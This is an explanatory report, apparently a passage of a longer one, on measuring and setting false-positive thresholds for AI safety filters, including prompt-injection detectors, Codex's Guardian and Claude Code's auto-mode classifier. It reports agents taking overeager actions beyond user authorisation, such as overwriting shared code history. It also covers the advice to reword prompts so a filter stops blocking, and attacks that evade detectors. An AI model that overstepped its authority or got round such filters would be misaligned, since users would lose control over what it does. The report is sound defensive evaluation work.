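Under this rule, the time lost to false alarms depends heavily on how quickly staff can investigate them. Suppose a team receives ten false severe alerts a month, clears eight in time, and pauses its work for six hours after each of the other two. It loses 12 hours. If better logs allowed it to clear nine in time, it would lose six hours from the same number of false alerts.

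If an alert is real but staff receive it after 30 minutes and need the full 30 minutes to investigate, the activity could continue for an hour after the monitor detects it. Staff can stop an experiment sooner, and OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds to a page. OpenAI hasn't published the number of alerts or the share that were false, so outsiders can't estimate how much work the rule interrupts.

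### A faulty update to Codex

A filter update can cause a burst of false alarms across many users. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (Vaughan, 2026) describes one such burst in Codex. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI released version 0.144.0 with new instructions for Guardian, a model that reviews the agent's actions. According to Vaughan, Guardian then mistook ordinary uploads of code to private repositories for data theft. It also flagged scripts that replace old passwords and keys, and the routine publication of software packages. On 13 July, OpenAI released another version that restored the previous instructions.

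The evidence for the scale of this event is weak. Vaughan's account is a personal blog post with no false-positive rate or number of affected users. In the release note it quotes, OpenAI confirms that it rolled back "a prompting regression" but doesn't explain what went wrong. Vaughan also counts at least ten substantive complaints on Codex's public issue tracker between April and July. Most of those listed concern a separate filter for cybersecurity misuse, so the count doesn't measure the effect of the July update.

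A brief rise in the FPR can still account for much of the harm that false alarms do in a year. If an update raises the FPR to 25 times its normal level for four days, users receive as many false alarms in that time as they normally would in 100 days. Releasing the update to 1% of users first would prevent 99% of the extra false alarms, provided that these users are typical. A reference set that included an upload to a private repository would probably have revealed this fault before release.

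Vaughan argues that instructions written in ordinary language are especially fragile, because a small change to them can unpredictably alter which actions are allowed or blocked.

### Habituation and switching the safeguard off

Before auto mode, Claude Code asked users to approve most commands. These prompts had the same practical effect as a filter with a very high false-positive rate, because they interrupted users for many harmless actions. People who see the same prompt repeatedly may start approving it without reading it, which psychologists call habituation.

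Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. That figure alone is poor evidence that users approve out of habit, since a careful user would also approve 97% if only 3% of the commands were objectionable. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they read some requests closely, though plans may also need changes more often than single commands do.

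An experiment Anthropic published in August 2026 provides more direct evidence. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no harmful effect.

| | Stopped by the tester | Approved by the tester | Total |
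|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked by auto mode | 137 | 800 | 937 (89%) |
| Allowed by auto mode | 6 | 110 | 116 (11%) |
| Total | 143 (13.6%) | 910 (86.4%) | 1,053 |

Sampling error can't explain a difference this large. The 95% interval for the testers' detection rate is about 12% to 16%. Auto mode alone stopped 800 commands, while the tester alone stopped six.

The testers also stopped fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Long exposure within the session can't explain most of their failures, because even early on they approved more than four fifths of the dangerous commands. They may have arrived with a habit of approving prompts, or they may not have recognised the danger. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised the timing of the dangerous command, so part of the decline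 could come from differences between people who had short and long sessions.

Anthropic ran the comparison on its own product, and the testers worked in an environment set up for the study. They had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. The comparison also doesn't include false alarms, so readers have to consider the 89% result alongside a false-positive rate measured on other data.

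Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI tools, accepts that constant approval requests don't make people behave safely. But he points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection.

Data from real use are consistent with the experiment. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users weren't assigned to a mode at random, so differences in the work they did may explain some of the gap.

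People also work around safeguards that interrupt them unnecessarily. Vaughan advises developers wrongly blocked by Codex's cybersecurity filter to replace words that tend to trigger it and to do security work in separate, short sessions. This may help a legitimate developer finish a task, but it also makes their requests look more like those of an attacker testing the filter's limits.

Many users turn permission prompts off. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permissions or turned off its prompts for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. If a quarter of sessions ran without a filter that stops 89% of dangerous commands, and such commands were equally common in every session, the filter would stop only about 67% of them overall.

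## Setting the threshold against detection power

An operator can reduce false alarms by raising a filter's threshold, but the filter then misses more attacks. How many more it misses depends on how well its scores separate attacks from legitimate items, so two filters set to the same false-positive rate (FPR) can catch very different shares of attacks.

### The ROC curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the FPR at every possible threshold. To draw one, a tester scores a set of attacks and a set of legitimate items, then starts with the threshold above the highest score, where the filter flags nothing and both rates are zero. As the tester lowers the threshold, the curve moves up each time the threshold passes an attack's score and right each time it passes a legitimate item's score. The curve ends where the filter flags everything and both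 rates are 100%.

The area under the curve (AUC, also written AUROC) is the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random legitimate item. It is 1 for a perfect filter and 0.5 for guessing. The AUC can mislead because it averages the detection rate over all FPRs from 0% to 100%, almost all of which are too high to use. A filter that caught no attacks at FPRs below 1% and every attack at higher FPRs would still have an AUC of 0.99.

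OpenAI publishes test results in its documentation for a guardrail that checks an agent's tool calls and their results. On 1,000 synthetic records, half of them attacks or other misaligned actions, the small model gpt-4.1-nano had an AUC of 0.943 but detected none of the misaligned actions at a 1% FPR. The default model, gpt-4.1-mini, had an AUC of 0.993 and detected 98.6% at the same FPR.

The documentation also gives gpt-4.1-nano's precision at three detection rates. Because half of the records were attacks, the FPR equals detection rate × (1/precision − 1).

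| Detection rate | Precision | Implied FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.982 | about 1.5% |
| 90% | 0.845 | about 17% |
| 95% | 0.695 | about 42% |

The model therefore caught none of the attacks at an FPR of 1% and 80% of them at about 1.5%. OpenAI doesn't explain the jump, but tied scores are the likely cause. If the model gave its highest confidence to most of the attacks and also to seven or eight of the 500 harmless records, no threshold could flag those attacks without flagging those records too, and a 1% limit allows only five false alarms. The detection rate of zero depends on two or three records, so it could easily change in another sample. An operator who can accept an FPR of 1.5% might find the model useful, while one who needs 0.1% would not, and the AUC doesn't help either of them decide.

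Moving the threshold also can't remove false alarms that score as high as obvious attacks. Shire and Kim's fine-tuned detectors assigned an attack probability above 0.9 to about a third of the security prompts they wrongly blocked. No threshold kept both the FPR on security prompts at or below 10% and the F1 score at or above 0.95, so a developer has to retrain or replace such a filter.

### PromptShield at very low false-positive rates

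Jacob and colleagues compared detection rates at fixed FPRs in 2025, when most evaluations of injection detectors reported only accuracy or AUC. Their detector, PromptShield, is a language model fine-tuned on 20,000 examples, about half of them attacks. They tested it on about 24,000 examples from other datasets. The harmless examples came from chatbot conversations (LMSYS), written instructions (databricks-dolly and natural-instructions) and Python exercises. Most of the attacks were harmless application inputs with instructions inserted into them.

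| Detector | AUC | Detection at 1% FPR | At 0.5% | At 0.1% | At 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptShield (8 billion parameters) | 0.998 | 94.8% | 87.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |
| PromptShield (184 million) | 0.976 | 43.2% | 40.5% | 31.5% | 0% |
| PromptGuard | 0.874 | 12.8% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 16.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| Fmops | 0.754 | 13.0% | 8.4% | 2.1% | 1.5% |
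| ProtectAI v2 | 0.705 | 2.0% | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 0.646 | 7.1% | 3.4% | 0% | 0% |

Even the best detector lost half its detection power when the false-positive limit fell from 1% to 0.05%. Detection by the smaller version of PromptShield fell to zero because too many harmless items had the maximum score, which probably also happened with gpt-4.1-nano.

The ranking of filters also depends on the FPR limit. PromptGuard has a much higher AUC than InjecGuard but catches fewer attacks at a 1% FPR. Jacob and colleagues conclude that InjecGuard is better at low FPRs. This is true at three of the four limits, but PromptGuard catches more attacks at 0.1%. The ranking of two other models, which they fine-tuned, also reverses. FLAN-T5-base caught 71% of attacks at a 1% FPR, against 56% for the larger FLAN-T5-large. At 0.05%, it caught 21% and the larger model caught 36%. An operator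 should therefore compare filters at the FPR that is acceptable for the product.

These figures probably overstate every detector's performance somewhat. Jacob and colleagues chose each threshold on the same data they used to measure detection, and acknowledge that they should have used separate validation data. The 24,000 items also include attacks, so the 0.05% column depends on fewer than 12 false alarms. The test left out long conversations and tool calls, which are now among the main uses of such detectors.

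### Newer comparisons

Liu tested 15 detectors in October 2026 on the tool results of two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, and on BIPIA, an older collection of emails, tables and programming answers with planted instructions. The table gives detection rates for six of them, with the threshold set for a 1% FPR on each benchmark.

| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
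| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |

The best detectors in 2026 catch far more attacks on agents than older ones, but no detector leads on every benchmark. Liu used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, to measure how well detector rankings agreed between benchmarks. For detection, τ was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks. For the FPR at each detector's default threshold, τ was 0.67 between the agent benchmarks. A test on another company's agent may therefore give a fair idea of which filters raise many false alarms, but a poor idea of which filters catch attacks.

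Training data explains part of the pattern. PIGuard's training set included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. It also contained 53 of the 62 attack texts that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside tool results. PIGuard caught those 53 no more often than the other nine, which it had never seen (52.1% versus 55.8%).

*From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower detection at a 1% FPR. On 47,611 examples, Prompt Guard 2 caught about 1% of attacks, GPT-5.5 prompted to act as a judge caught 8.4%, and Jev, a commercial model trained to return probabilities for decisions, caught 12.5%. GPT-5.5 had the highest AUC, at 0.897 against Jev's 0.871, so ranking by AUC again gave a different winner from ranking by detection at a 1% FPR.

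The mix of data makes this an unusually hard test. About 97% of the harmless examples came from Shire and Kim's PIDS-Bench, which includes prompts chosen because they resemble attacks, while 86% of the attacks came from BIPIA. The threshold must be high to limit false alarms on the difficult harmless prompts, so the detector misses many of the BIPIA attacks. The results show how badly a detector can do on traffic unlike its training data, but they don't predict detection rates in an ordinary product.

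A better filter can reduce false positives and missed attacks at once. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested detectors on web pages and found that general models with higher F1 scores usually had higher FPRs too. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest FPR of the leading models, 3.8% to 4.8%, with F1 scores of 84 to 87. A specialised detector with 0.8 billion parameters had F1 scores of 93 to 98 and FPRs of 1.4% to 7.4%. Those FPRs would still be too high for an agent that reads hundreds of pages a day.

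### Weighing the costs

One way to choose a threshold is to compare the expected cost of flagging an item with the expected cost of letting it through. Let p be the probability that the item is an attack, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. Flagging has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and passing the item has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

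p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Lan and colleagues assign illustrative losses of 1 to a false alarm and 100 to a miss. The rule then flags any item with more than a 1 in 101 chance of being an attack.

A filter's score is often a poor substitute for p. Suppose a filter trained on equal numbers of attacks and legitimate items gives a request a score of 0.99. In the training mix, the odds that the request is an attack are 99 to 1. If only one request in 10,000 is an attack, the odds fall to 99 to 9,999, a probability of about 1%. With Lan and colleagues' costs, the operator should therefore set the threshold at a score of about 0.99, not 0.0099.

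The score must also be calibrated, meaning that about 90% of items scored 0.9 are attacks in the mix of items the developer calibrated it for. In Lan and colleagues' test, the larger Prompt Guard 2 gave the attacks it missed an average attack probability of only 1.1%. Temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every score by a constant fitted to labelled data, raised that average to 29%, but the probabilities still differed from the observed share of attacks by an average of 57 percentage points. Such rescaling also leaves the ROC curve unchanged, because it keeps the items in the same order.

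An operator with a measured ROC curve can apply the same reasoning without assuming the scores are accurate probabilities. The next table applies PromptShield's detection rates to a service that receives 1,000,000 requests a day, 100 of them attacks. One unit of harm is the average harm from a false alarm, counting all kinds of harm.

| Setting | False alarms | Missed attacks | Total cost if a miss costs 100 | Total cost if a miss costs 1,000 |
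|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 100 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.05% FPR | 500 | 52.5 | 5,750 | 53,000 |
| 0.1% FPR | 1,000 | 34.7 | 4,470 | 35,700 |
| 0.5% FPR | 5,000 | 12.2 | 6,220 | 17,200 |
| 1% FPR | 10,000 | 5.2 | 10,520 | 15,200 |

If a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, the best of these settings is an FPR of 0.1%, and the 1% setting is slightly worse than no filter, although it catches 95% of attacks. If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful, the 1% setting is best. If it is only ten times as harmful, even the 0.05% setting results in slightly more total harm than no filter, 1,025 against 1,000. Raising the base rate of attacks tenfold has the same effect on the best setting as making a miss ten times as harmful.

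### Capping the false-positive rate

Operators often can't agree on how serious a miss is, and they rarely know the base rate well. The Neyman–Pearson rule, which needs neither estimate, maximises the detection rate while keeping the FPR at or below a chosen cap, such as 0.1%. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, recommend it when people disagree about how serious the errors are or find it morally unacceptable to put a price on them.

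In theory, both rules rank items by their likelihood ratio, which is how often such an item occurs among attacks divided by how often it occurs among legitimate items. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, which *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* states formally, shows that this ranking gives the best detector under a cap. The cost rule sets its cut-off from the costs and the base rate, while the Neyman–Pearson rule sets it from the cap.

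If the threshold is lowered until the measured FPR on a benign test set just reaches the cap, the true FPR will exceed the cap about half the time, because the measured rate is as likely to be too low as too high. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) applied a 5% cap this way to 1,000 simulated datasets, and only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true FPR below 5%.

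Their solution uses order statistics, which are simply scores sorted by size. It works for any filter that returns a score.

1. Collect n legitimate items that played no part in training the filter, and score them.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest, and consider the k-th score as the threshold.
3. Calculate the largest possible chance that the true FPR exceeds the cap α with this threshold. This is the sum of C(n, j) × (1 − α)^j × α^(n − j) for all j from k to n, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n.
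4. Choose the smallest k for which this chance is no more than the accepted risk δ, such as 5%.

The highest possible threshold of this kind is the largest of the n scores, for which the sum reduces to (1 − α)^n. If even that exceeds δ, the sample is too small. The method therefore needs

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

To cap the false-positive rate at 0.1% with 95% confidence, the operator needs at least 2,995 independent legitimate scores, because ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 is 2,994.2. This is the exact version of the rule of three from the earlier discussion of sample sizes.

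With only the minimum sample size, the operator has to set the threshold at the highest legitimate score, which may be much higher than necessary. A larger sample allows a lower threshold, which improves detection.

| Legitimate scores | Scores allowed above the threshold | Measured FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | 0 | 0% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 0.04% |
| 30,000 | 20 | 0.067% |
| 100,000 | 83 | 0.083% |

Published thresholds are often based on much smaller samples. *PVDetector* (2026), which studies injection attacks against narrow-purpose agents, calibrates thresholds to an FPR of at most 1% on 100 harmless queries, whereas the order-statistic method would need 299. With 100 queries, a threshold set at the highest score has up to a 37% chance of a true FPR above 1%. If one query scores above the threshold, the measured FPR is still 1%, but the chance is up to 74%.

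The guarantee requires the scores to be independent and drawn from the same traffic that the filter will later process. Ten thousand requests from a handful of automated jobs don't meet this requirement, and the cap may no longer hold after users change their behaviour. Attacks mislabelled as legitimate tend to have the highest scores, so the method sets the threshold higher than the cap requires and misses more attacks. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) shows that the original method is too conservative with mislabelled data, and offers a version that corrects for this by choosing a lower-ranked score as the threshold.

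Vendors' suggested thresholds come with no such guarantee. Cloudflare calls a limit of 30 on its injection score a good balance for most applications, 20 "conservative" and 50 "strict", but gives no FPR for any of them. The strict limit blocks the most legitimate prompts.

### Anthropic's threshold search

The first-generation jailbreak filters in *Constitutional Classifiers* are a practical example of the Neyman–Pearson approach. The input and output filters each have a threshold, and many pairs can give the same overall FPR. Anthropic tried different pairs and, among those that kept the whole system within three limits, chose the one that caught the most attacks in a set of test jailbreaks.

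| Harmless test data | Limit |
|---|---|
| WildChat conversations with several turns | Increase in FPR of at most 0.5 percentage points over the unguarded model |
| WildChat queries with a single turn | FPR of at most 5% |
| OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts sound alarming | Increase in FPR of at most 5 percentage points |

Setting a separate limit for each kind of data prevents the search from meeting an overall average while allowing many false alarms on one kind. The looser limit on OR-Bench makes sense because its prompts are deliberately difficult, but the paper doesn't explain why single-turn queries have a limit of 5%. The chosen system blocked 95% of held-out jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone, and raised refusals on live traffic by the 0.38 percentage points discussed earlier. Because the limits were not chosen with the order-statistic method, meeting them on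 the test data does not guarantee the same rates elsewhere.

Anthropic's earlier prototype put robustness first in both its design and its thresholds, and it refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. The improved version reduced the FPR to about 1.74%. Fewer attacks succeeded against it when Anthropic replayed a sample of prompts from its public testing programme, whereas raising the thresholds alone would have let more attacks through. However, participants had written those prompts against the prototype, and they might have found other weaknesses in the new version.

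Several changes besides the thresholds could explain why both rates improved. Anthropic greatly expanded the list of harmless topics it used to generate training examples, adding topics such as school chemistry and the safe storage of household products. It also varied the wording and format of its training data more widely. It built the new filters from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model than the prototype's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which mainly reduced the running cost. The paper doesn't report how much each change contributed to the fall from 44% to 1.74%.

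Anthropic found that adding examples of harmless topics to the training data for its later chemical-weapons filters improved robustness by more than 40%. These examples lower the scores of legitimate requests, so the operator can lower the threshold without exceeding the cap on false alarms. The filter then catches attacks that scored just below the old threshold.

### How the two rates age

A filter's detection rate tends to fall after release because attackers change their methods when it stops them. Its FPR on ordinary traffic tends to stay about the same unless the filter, the product or the mix of users changes, because ordinary users have no reason to change what they ask for. Liu used only fixed attacks from public benchmarks, and therefore calls the resulting detection rates upper bounds.

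From about 2016, researchers proposed many detectors for adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier give a wrong answer. They often set the threshold on unaltered images to give a fixed FPR, such as 5%, and reported the detection rate at that threshold. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner re-examined ten published detectors and found that an attacker who knew how each one worked could evade them all. The attacks didn't change how the detectors scored unaltered images, so the reported FPRs were still correct, but the detection rates had become almost meaningless. An FPR of 5% would also have meant 50,000 false alarms a day for a service that received 1,000,000 legitimate images a day.

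The fall in detection is easy to miss on live traffic. Suppose a filter with an FPR of 0.1% raises 1,000 false alarms a day and catches 65 of 100 attacks. If attackers adapt and the filter catches only 20, the daily flags fall from 1,065 to 1,020. This drop of 45 is about 1.4 standard deviations of the daily count, so it looks like ordinary variation. The operator needs regular tests with new attacks to notice the change.

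The two rules for choosing a threshold also respond differently when attackers adapt. A Neyman–Pearson threshold depends only on the scores of legitimate items, so attackers can't push the false-positive rate above its cap unless they can influence the data used to set the threshold. The cost rule depends on the probability that an item with a given score is an attack, which changes whenever attackers change their methods or numbers. If an operator lowers the threshold to recover lost detection, the filter also flags more legitimate users' items.

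### How strict the cap should be

The usual argument for a strict cap on false positives starts from the base rate. Jacob and colleagues argue that a detector should not treat false positives and missed attacks as equally important, because most inputs are harmless. They add that people typing into a chatbot are unlikely to attack themselves, so a provider that screens all its traffic for injections will mostly check messages that carry almost no risk. A strict cap also makes people less likely to switch the filter off in frustration, and the operator can verify that the filter meets it because legitimate data is plentiful. Other safeguards may stop some of the attacks that the filter misses.

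A strict cap on the FPR can make a filter hardly worth running. At a 0.05% FPR, six of the seven detectors in the PromptShield comparison caught less than 5% of attacks, and three of those six caught none. An operator who needs that FPR has to find a better filter, since no threshold will make the weak ones useful at that rate.

Where a single miss could be catastrophic, it may be better to set a minimum detection rate instead, then look for the lowest FPR that achieves it. *Shift-adjusted Neyman–Pearson classifiers via single index modeling (SACSIM)* describes both approaches in medicine, where doctors may want to limit unnecessary treatment or to make sure they rule out very few high-risk patients.

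Setting a threshold to miss almost no attacks can make a filter useless because it flags too many harmless items. When Lan and colleagues set a threshold for GPT-5.5 that prioritized avoiding misses, it missed no attacks in the calibration data but flagged 98.6% of the harmless items. A minimum detection rate is also harder to guarantee than a cap on false alarms. Showing that a filter misses less than 1% of attacks requires testing it on 299 independent attacks without a single miss, and the result holds only for future attacks of the same kind.

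The detection rate a filter needs depends partly on whether a single successful attack gives the attacker everything. If a filter catches 95% of attempts and an attacker can make 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 92%. At 99% detection, the chance is still about 40%. For an agent that could transfer a company's money in one step, these odds are a strong reason to accept more false alarms and to limit the number of attempts.

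Some harmful projects require many successes in a row. *Constitutional Classifiers* illustrates this with a simple model of a scientific process in which 50 steps must all succeed. The attacker gets a fully detailed answer for 60% of the steps and a partial one for the rest, yet the filters reduce the chance of completing the process by about five orders of magnitude. The paper presents the model as only illustrative, since it treats the steps as independent and real attackers can ask again after a mistake. But if harm depends on many correct answers, a filter can provide substantial protection without catching every attempt, which weakens the case for tolerating a very high FPR.

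An operator can also set two thresholds with different responses. Cloudflare's example rules block prompts scoring below 20 and challenge those scoring below 40, where lower scores are more suspicious. Comparing expected harms supports this arrangement. If a refusal does 1 unit of harm and a missed attack does 100, refusing is worthwhile when the probability of an attack is above about 1%. If asking for confirmation does 0.1 units of harm and stops attacks equally well, it is worthwhile above about 0.1%. Confirmation usually stops fewer attacks than refusal, so the operator would have to measure how many people approve a flagged action before setting the threshold for confirmation.

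## Combining several filters

Most products run more than one filter, and the false-positive rate (FPR) that users experience depends on how the system combines the filters' outputs. If any filter can block an item on its own, the system catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. Requiring a second filter to confirm the first reduces false alarms but misses more attacks.

If any filter can block, a legitimate item gets through only when every filter passes it. When the filters make their errors independently,

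combined FPR = 1 − (1 − FPR₁) × (1 − FPR₂) × … × (1 − FPRₖ).

Five independent filters with an FPR of 0.5% each block about 2.5% of legitimate items, which at rates this low is nearly the sum of the individual rates. Two independent filters that each catch 80% of attacks catch 96% together, because only 4% of attacks (20% of 20%) get past both.

In a cascade, the second filter examines only what the first one flagged, and the system blocks an item only if both flag it:

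combined FPR = FPR₁ × share of the first filter's false alarms that the second also flags.

If the first filter flags 5% of legitimate items and the second upholds 2% of those flags, the combined FPR is 0.1%. Adding the second filter also lowers detection. If the first filter catches 95% of attacks and the second upholds 90% of those flags, together they stop 85.5% of attacks. The second filter can't recover an attack that the first missed, so developers usually give the first filter a low threshold and accept many false alarms from it.

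Majority voting falls between these arrangements. *WAInjectBench* (2025), a benchmark of injection detectors for agents that browse the web, compares ensembles that flag an item when any detector flags it against ensembles that require a majority. The table shows the calculation for three independent filters, each with an FPR of 1% and a detection rate of 90%.

| Rule for blocking | Combined FPR | Combined detection rate |
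|---|---|---|
| Any filter flags | 2.97% | 99.9% |
| At least two flag | 0.03% | 97.2% |
| All three flag | 0.0001% | 72.9% |

A majority vote improves both rates here, but only because the filters make errors independently. If all three always made the same mistakes, every rule would give a 1% false-positive rate and a 90% detection rate.

### When filters make the same mistakes

Real filters often share training data, or react to the same alarming words. For two filters with false-positive rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both flag a legitimate item is

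p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. The next table applies this to two filters with an FPR of 0.5% each.

| Correlation | FPR if either can block | FPR if both must flag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.998% | 0.0025% |
| 0.1 | 0.948% | 0.052% |
| 0.3 | 0.848% | 0.152% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Correlation between two filters has little effect on the combined FPR when either filter can block an item, but it can have a large effect in a cascade, where the second filter checks only what the first one flagged. A correlation of only 0.1 raises the cascade's FPR to about 21 times what it would be if the filters were independent. Multiplying two rates measured separately on ordinary traffic can therefore greatly underestimate the cascade's FPR. The second filter's rate has to be measured on legitimate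 items that the first one flagged.

A cascade catches more attacks when its filters tend to catch the same ones. If two filters each catch 80% of attacks, the cascade catches 64% when they are independent and about 69% when their detections have a correlation of 0.3. The best second filter therefore catches the same attacks as the first but raises false alarms on different items.

Formulas for larger groups of detectors have the same weakness. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026) derives an upper bound on the FPR of a vote among detectors attached to different layers of one model, and concludes that the FPR approaches zero as layers are added. If errors are independent, a bound of this kind is about 0.17% for 20 detectors with an FPR of 10% each and a vote that needs at least half of them to flag an input. But detectors that read neighbouring layers of the same model probably share many errors, and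 if they shared all of them, the FPR would stay at 10%.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured the overlap directly. They applied seven safeguards to Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, including a separate guard model, two probes and a system prompt that encourages refusal. They sent 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to harmful ones and counted every prompt that didn't get an answer.

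| Way of combining the seven safeguards | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|
| Calculated, if errors overlapped completely | 39% |
| Counted, prompts that at least one safeguard refused when tested alone | 60% |
| Calculated, if errors were independent | 81% |
| Measured on the assembled system | 83% |

The 60% suggests that the safeguards refuse many of the same prompts. Some of this overlap comes from the guarded model itself, which refuses 8% of the prompts without any safeguard, so those refusals count toward every safeguard's total. If they are counted only once, we would expect about 68% if the safeguards refused prompts independently, much closer to 60%.

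The assembled system refused all 60 of those prompts and another 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Two of the safeguards change how the model generates its answer, one by adding a system prompt and the other by taking a vote over altered copies of the request. These changes affect what the other safeguards receive, so the combined result can't be calculated from separate tests. The assembled system refused 398 of 400 harmless prompts from OR-Bench.

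Vicuna is far weaker than current models, and both sets of prompts resemble harmful requests, so an ordinary product would not have rates like these. But the reason for testing the complete system applies to any product in which one safeguard changes another's input.

### What each filter adds

A filter that looks useful alone may add little to a system that already has others. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's main test, attacks succeeded 3% of the time against the guard model alone and 2% against all seven safeguards, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The guard model alone left 26% of the harmless prompts unanswered, and adding the other six safeguards raised that to 83%.

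To find each filter's marginal contribution, the operator needs every filter's verdict on the same items. Many systems stop checking once one filter blocks an item, so the later filters produce no verdict. The operator can instead run all the filters on a random sample of traffic, log every score, and have graders judge the flagged items. The table shows a hypothetical result for 1,000,000 requests. Together, the three filters raise 500 false alarms and catch 95 attacks.

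| Filter | False alarms | False alarms from this filter alone | Attacks caught | Attacks caught by this filter alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 300 | 220 | 60 | 5 |
| Tool results | 200 | 90 | 70 | 25 |
| Output | 150 | 60 | 40 | 10 |

The input filter catches 60 attacks, but the other filters would catch 55 of them without it. Removing it would prevent 220 of the 500 false alarms but let through five of the 95 attacks. The operator might instead raise the input filter's threshold, or use the filter only to decide what the other filters examine.

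Adding up the marginal contributions of several filters doesn't show how many attacks would be missed if all of them were removed. If two filters catch the same 30 attacks and no other filter catches them, each appears to add nothing, but removing both would let all 30 through. The operator should remove one filter at a time and recalculate the marginal contributions of the remaining filters from the logs after each removal.

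A correlation coefficient is a poor substitute for these counts. When Alotaibi and Ahmed scored all seven safeguards on the same 800 attack prompts, two of them blocked none. Their results were perfectly correlated only because both left the model's answers unchanged. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend including the unguarded model in any comparison like this to reveal filters that do nothing.

In a cascade, the second filter checks only what the first one flags, so the ordinary logs also lack its results for traffic that the first filter passed. The operator can send the second filter a small random sample of that traffic to look for attacks that the first is missing.

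### The two stages of auto mode

In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier that reviews an agent's actions is a two-stage cascade. A fast first stage outputs yes or no in a single token and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the same model examines the action again, reasoning step by step before deciding. Anthropic published results for the fast stage alone and for both stages together. "Overeager" actions are those that go beyond what the user authorised. The last column is calculated from these results by division.

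| Test data | Measure | Fast stage alone | Both stages | Fast-stage flags upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 internal tool calls | FPR | 8.5% | 0.4% | 4.7% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% | 89% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% | 96% |

Without the reasoning stage, the classifier would wrongly deny about one legitimate call in 12. The reasoning stage clears about 810 of the 850 false alarms in 10,000 calls, but it also clears about one in nine of the overeager actions that the fast stage caught.

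Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous actions are. Suppose one scored action in 10,000 is dangerous and the miss rates for real overeager actions apply. In 1,000,000 actions, the reasoning stage prevents about 81,000 false alarms and lets through about ten more dangerous actions. That is roughly 7,800 false alarms prevented for each extra miss. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the ratio would be about 780. Some single actions, such as deleting a production database, could easily do more harm than 780 retries.

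The two stages use the same model, and their prompts differ only in the final instruction. The reasoning stage still removes 95% of the false alarms, even though one would expect such similar stages to share many errors. The shared prompt text also saves computation, because the system can reuse most of the work from the fast stage.

Anthropic's account of the misses suggests that reasoning can cause a filter to miss real dangers because a stage that looks carefully for signs of consent will sometimes find them where the user gave none. In most of the misses its staff examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented. For example, it took "Clean up the PR" (a request to tidy a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the code's shared history.

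Anthropic also tried to make different safeguards fail on different attacks by restricting the input to each one. The action classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results, where planted instructions would appear. A separate probe checks the tool results. This separation makes the classifier less accurate, since its input doesn't show whether the agent looked up a job's identifier or invented it. A version given only tool calls had the lowest miss rate of those Anthropic tried, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

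Besides the small number of real overeager actions, these results have three limits:

- In August 2026, Anthropic announced auto mode as the default for most of its paid plans, whose customers may work quite differently from the employees whose calls it tested.
- Because Anthropic doesn't describe how it labelled those calls, dangerous ones that it counted as benign may have distorted both false-positive rates.
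- Anthropic tuned the fast stage on the same set of overeager actions that it used to measure the 6.6%. The fast stage may therefore miss more on new data, and the loss from adding the reasoning stage may look larger than it is.

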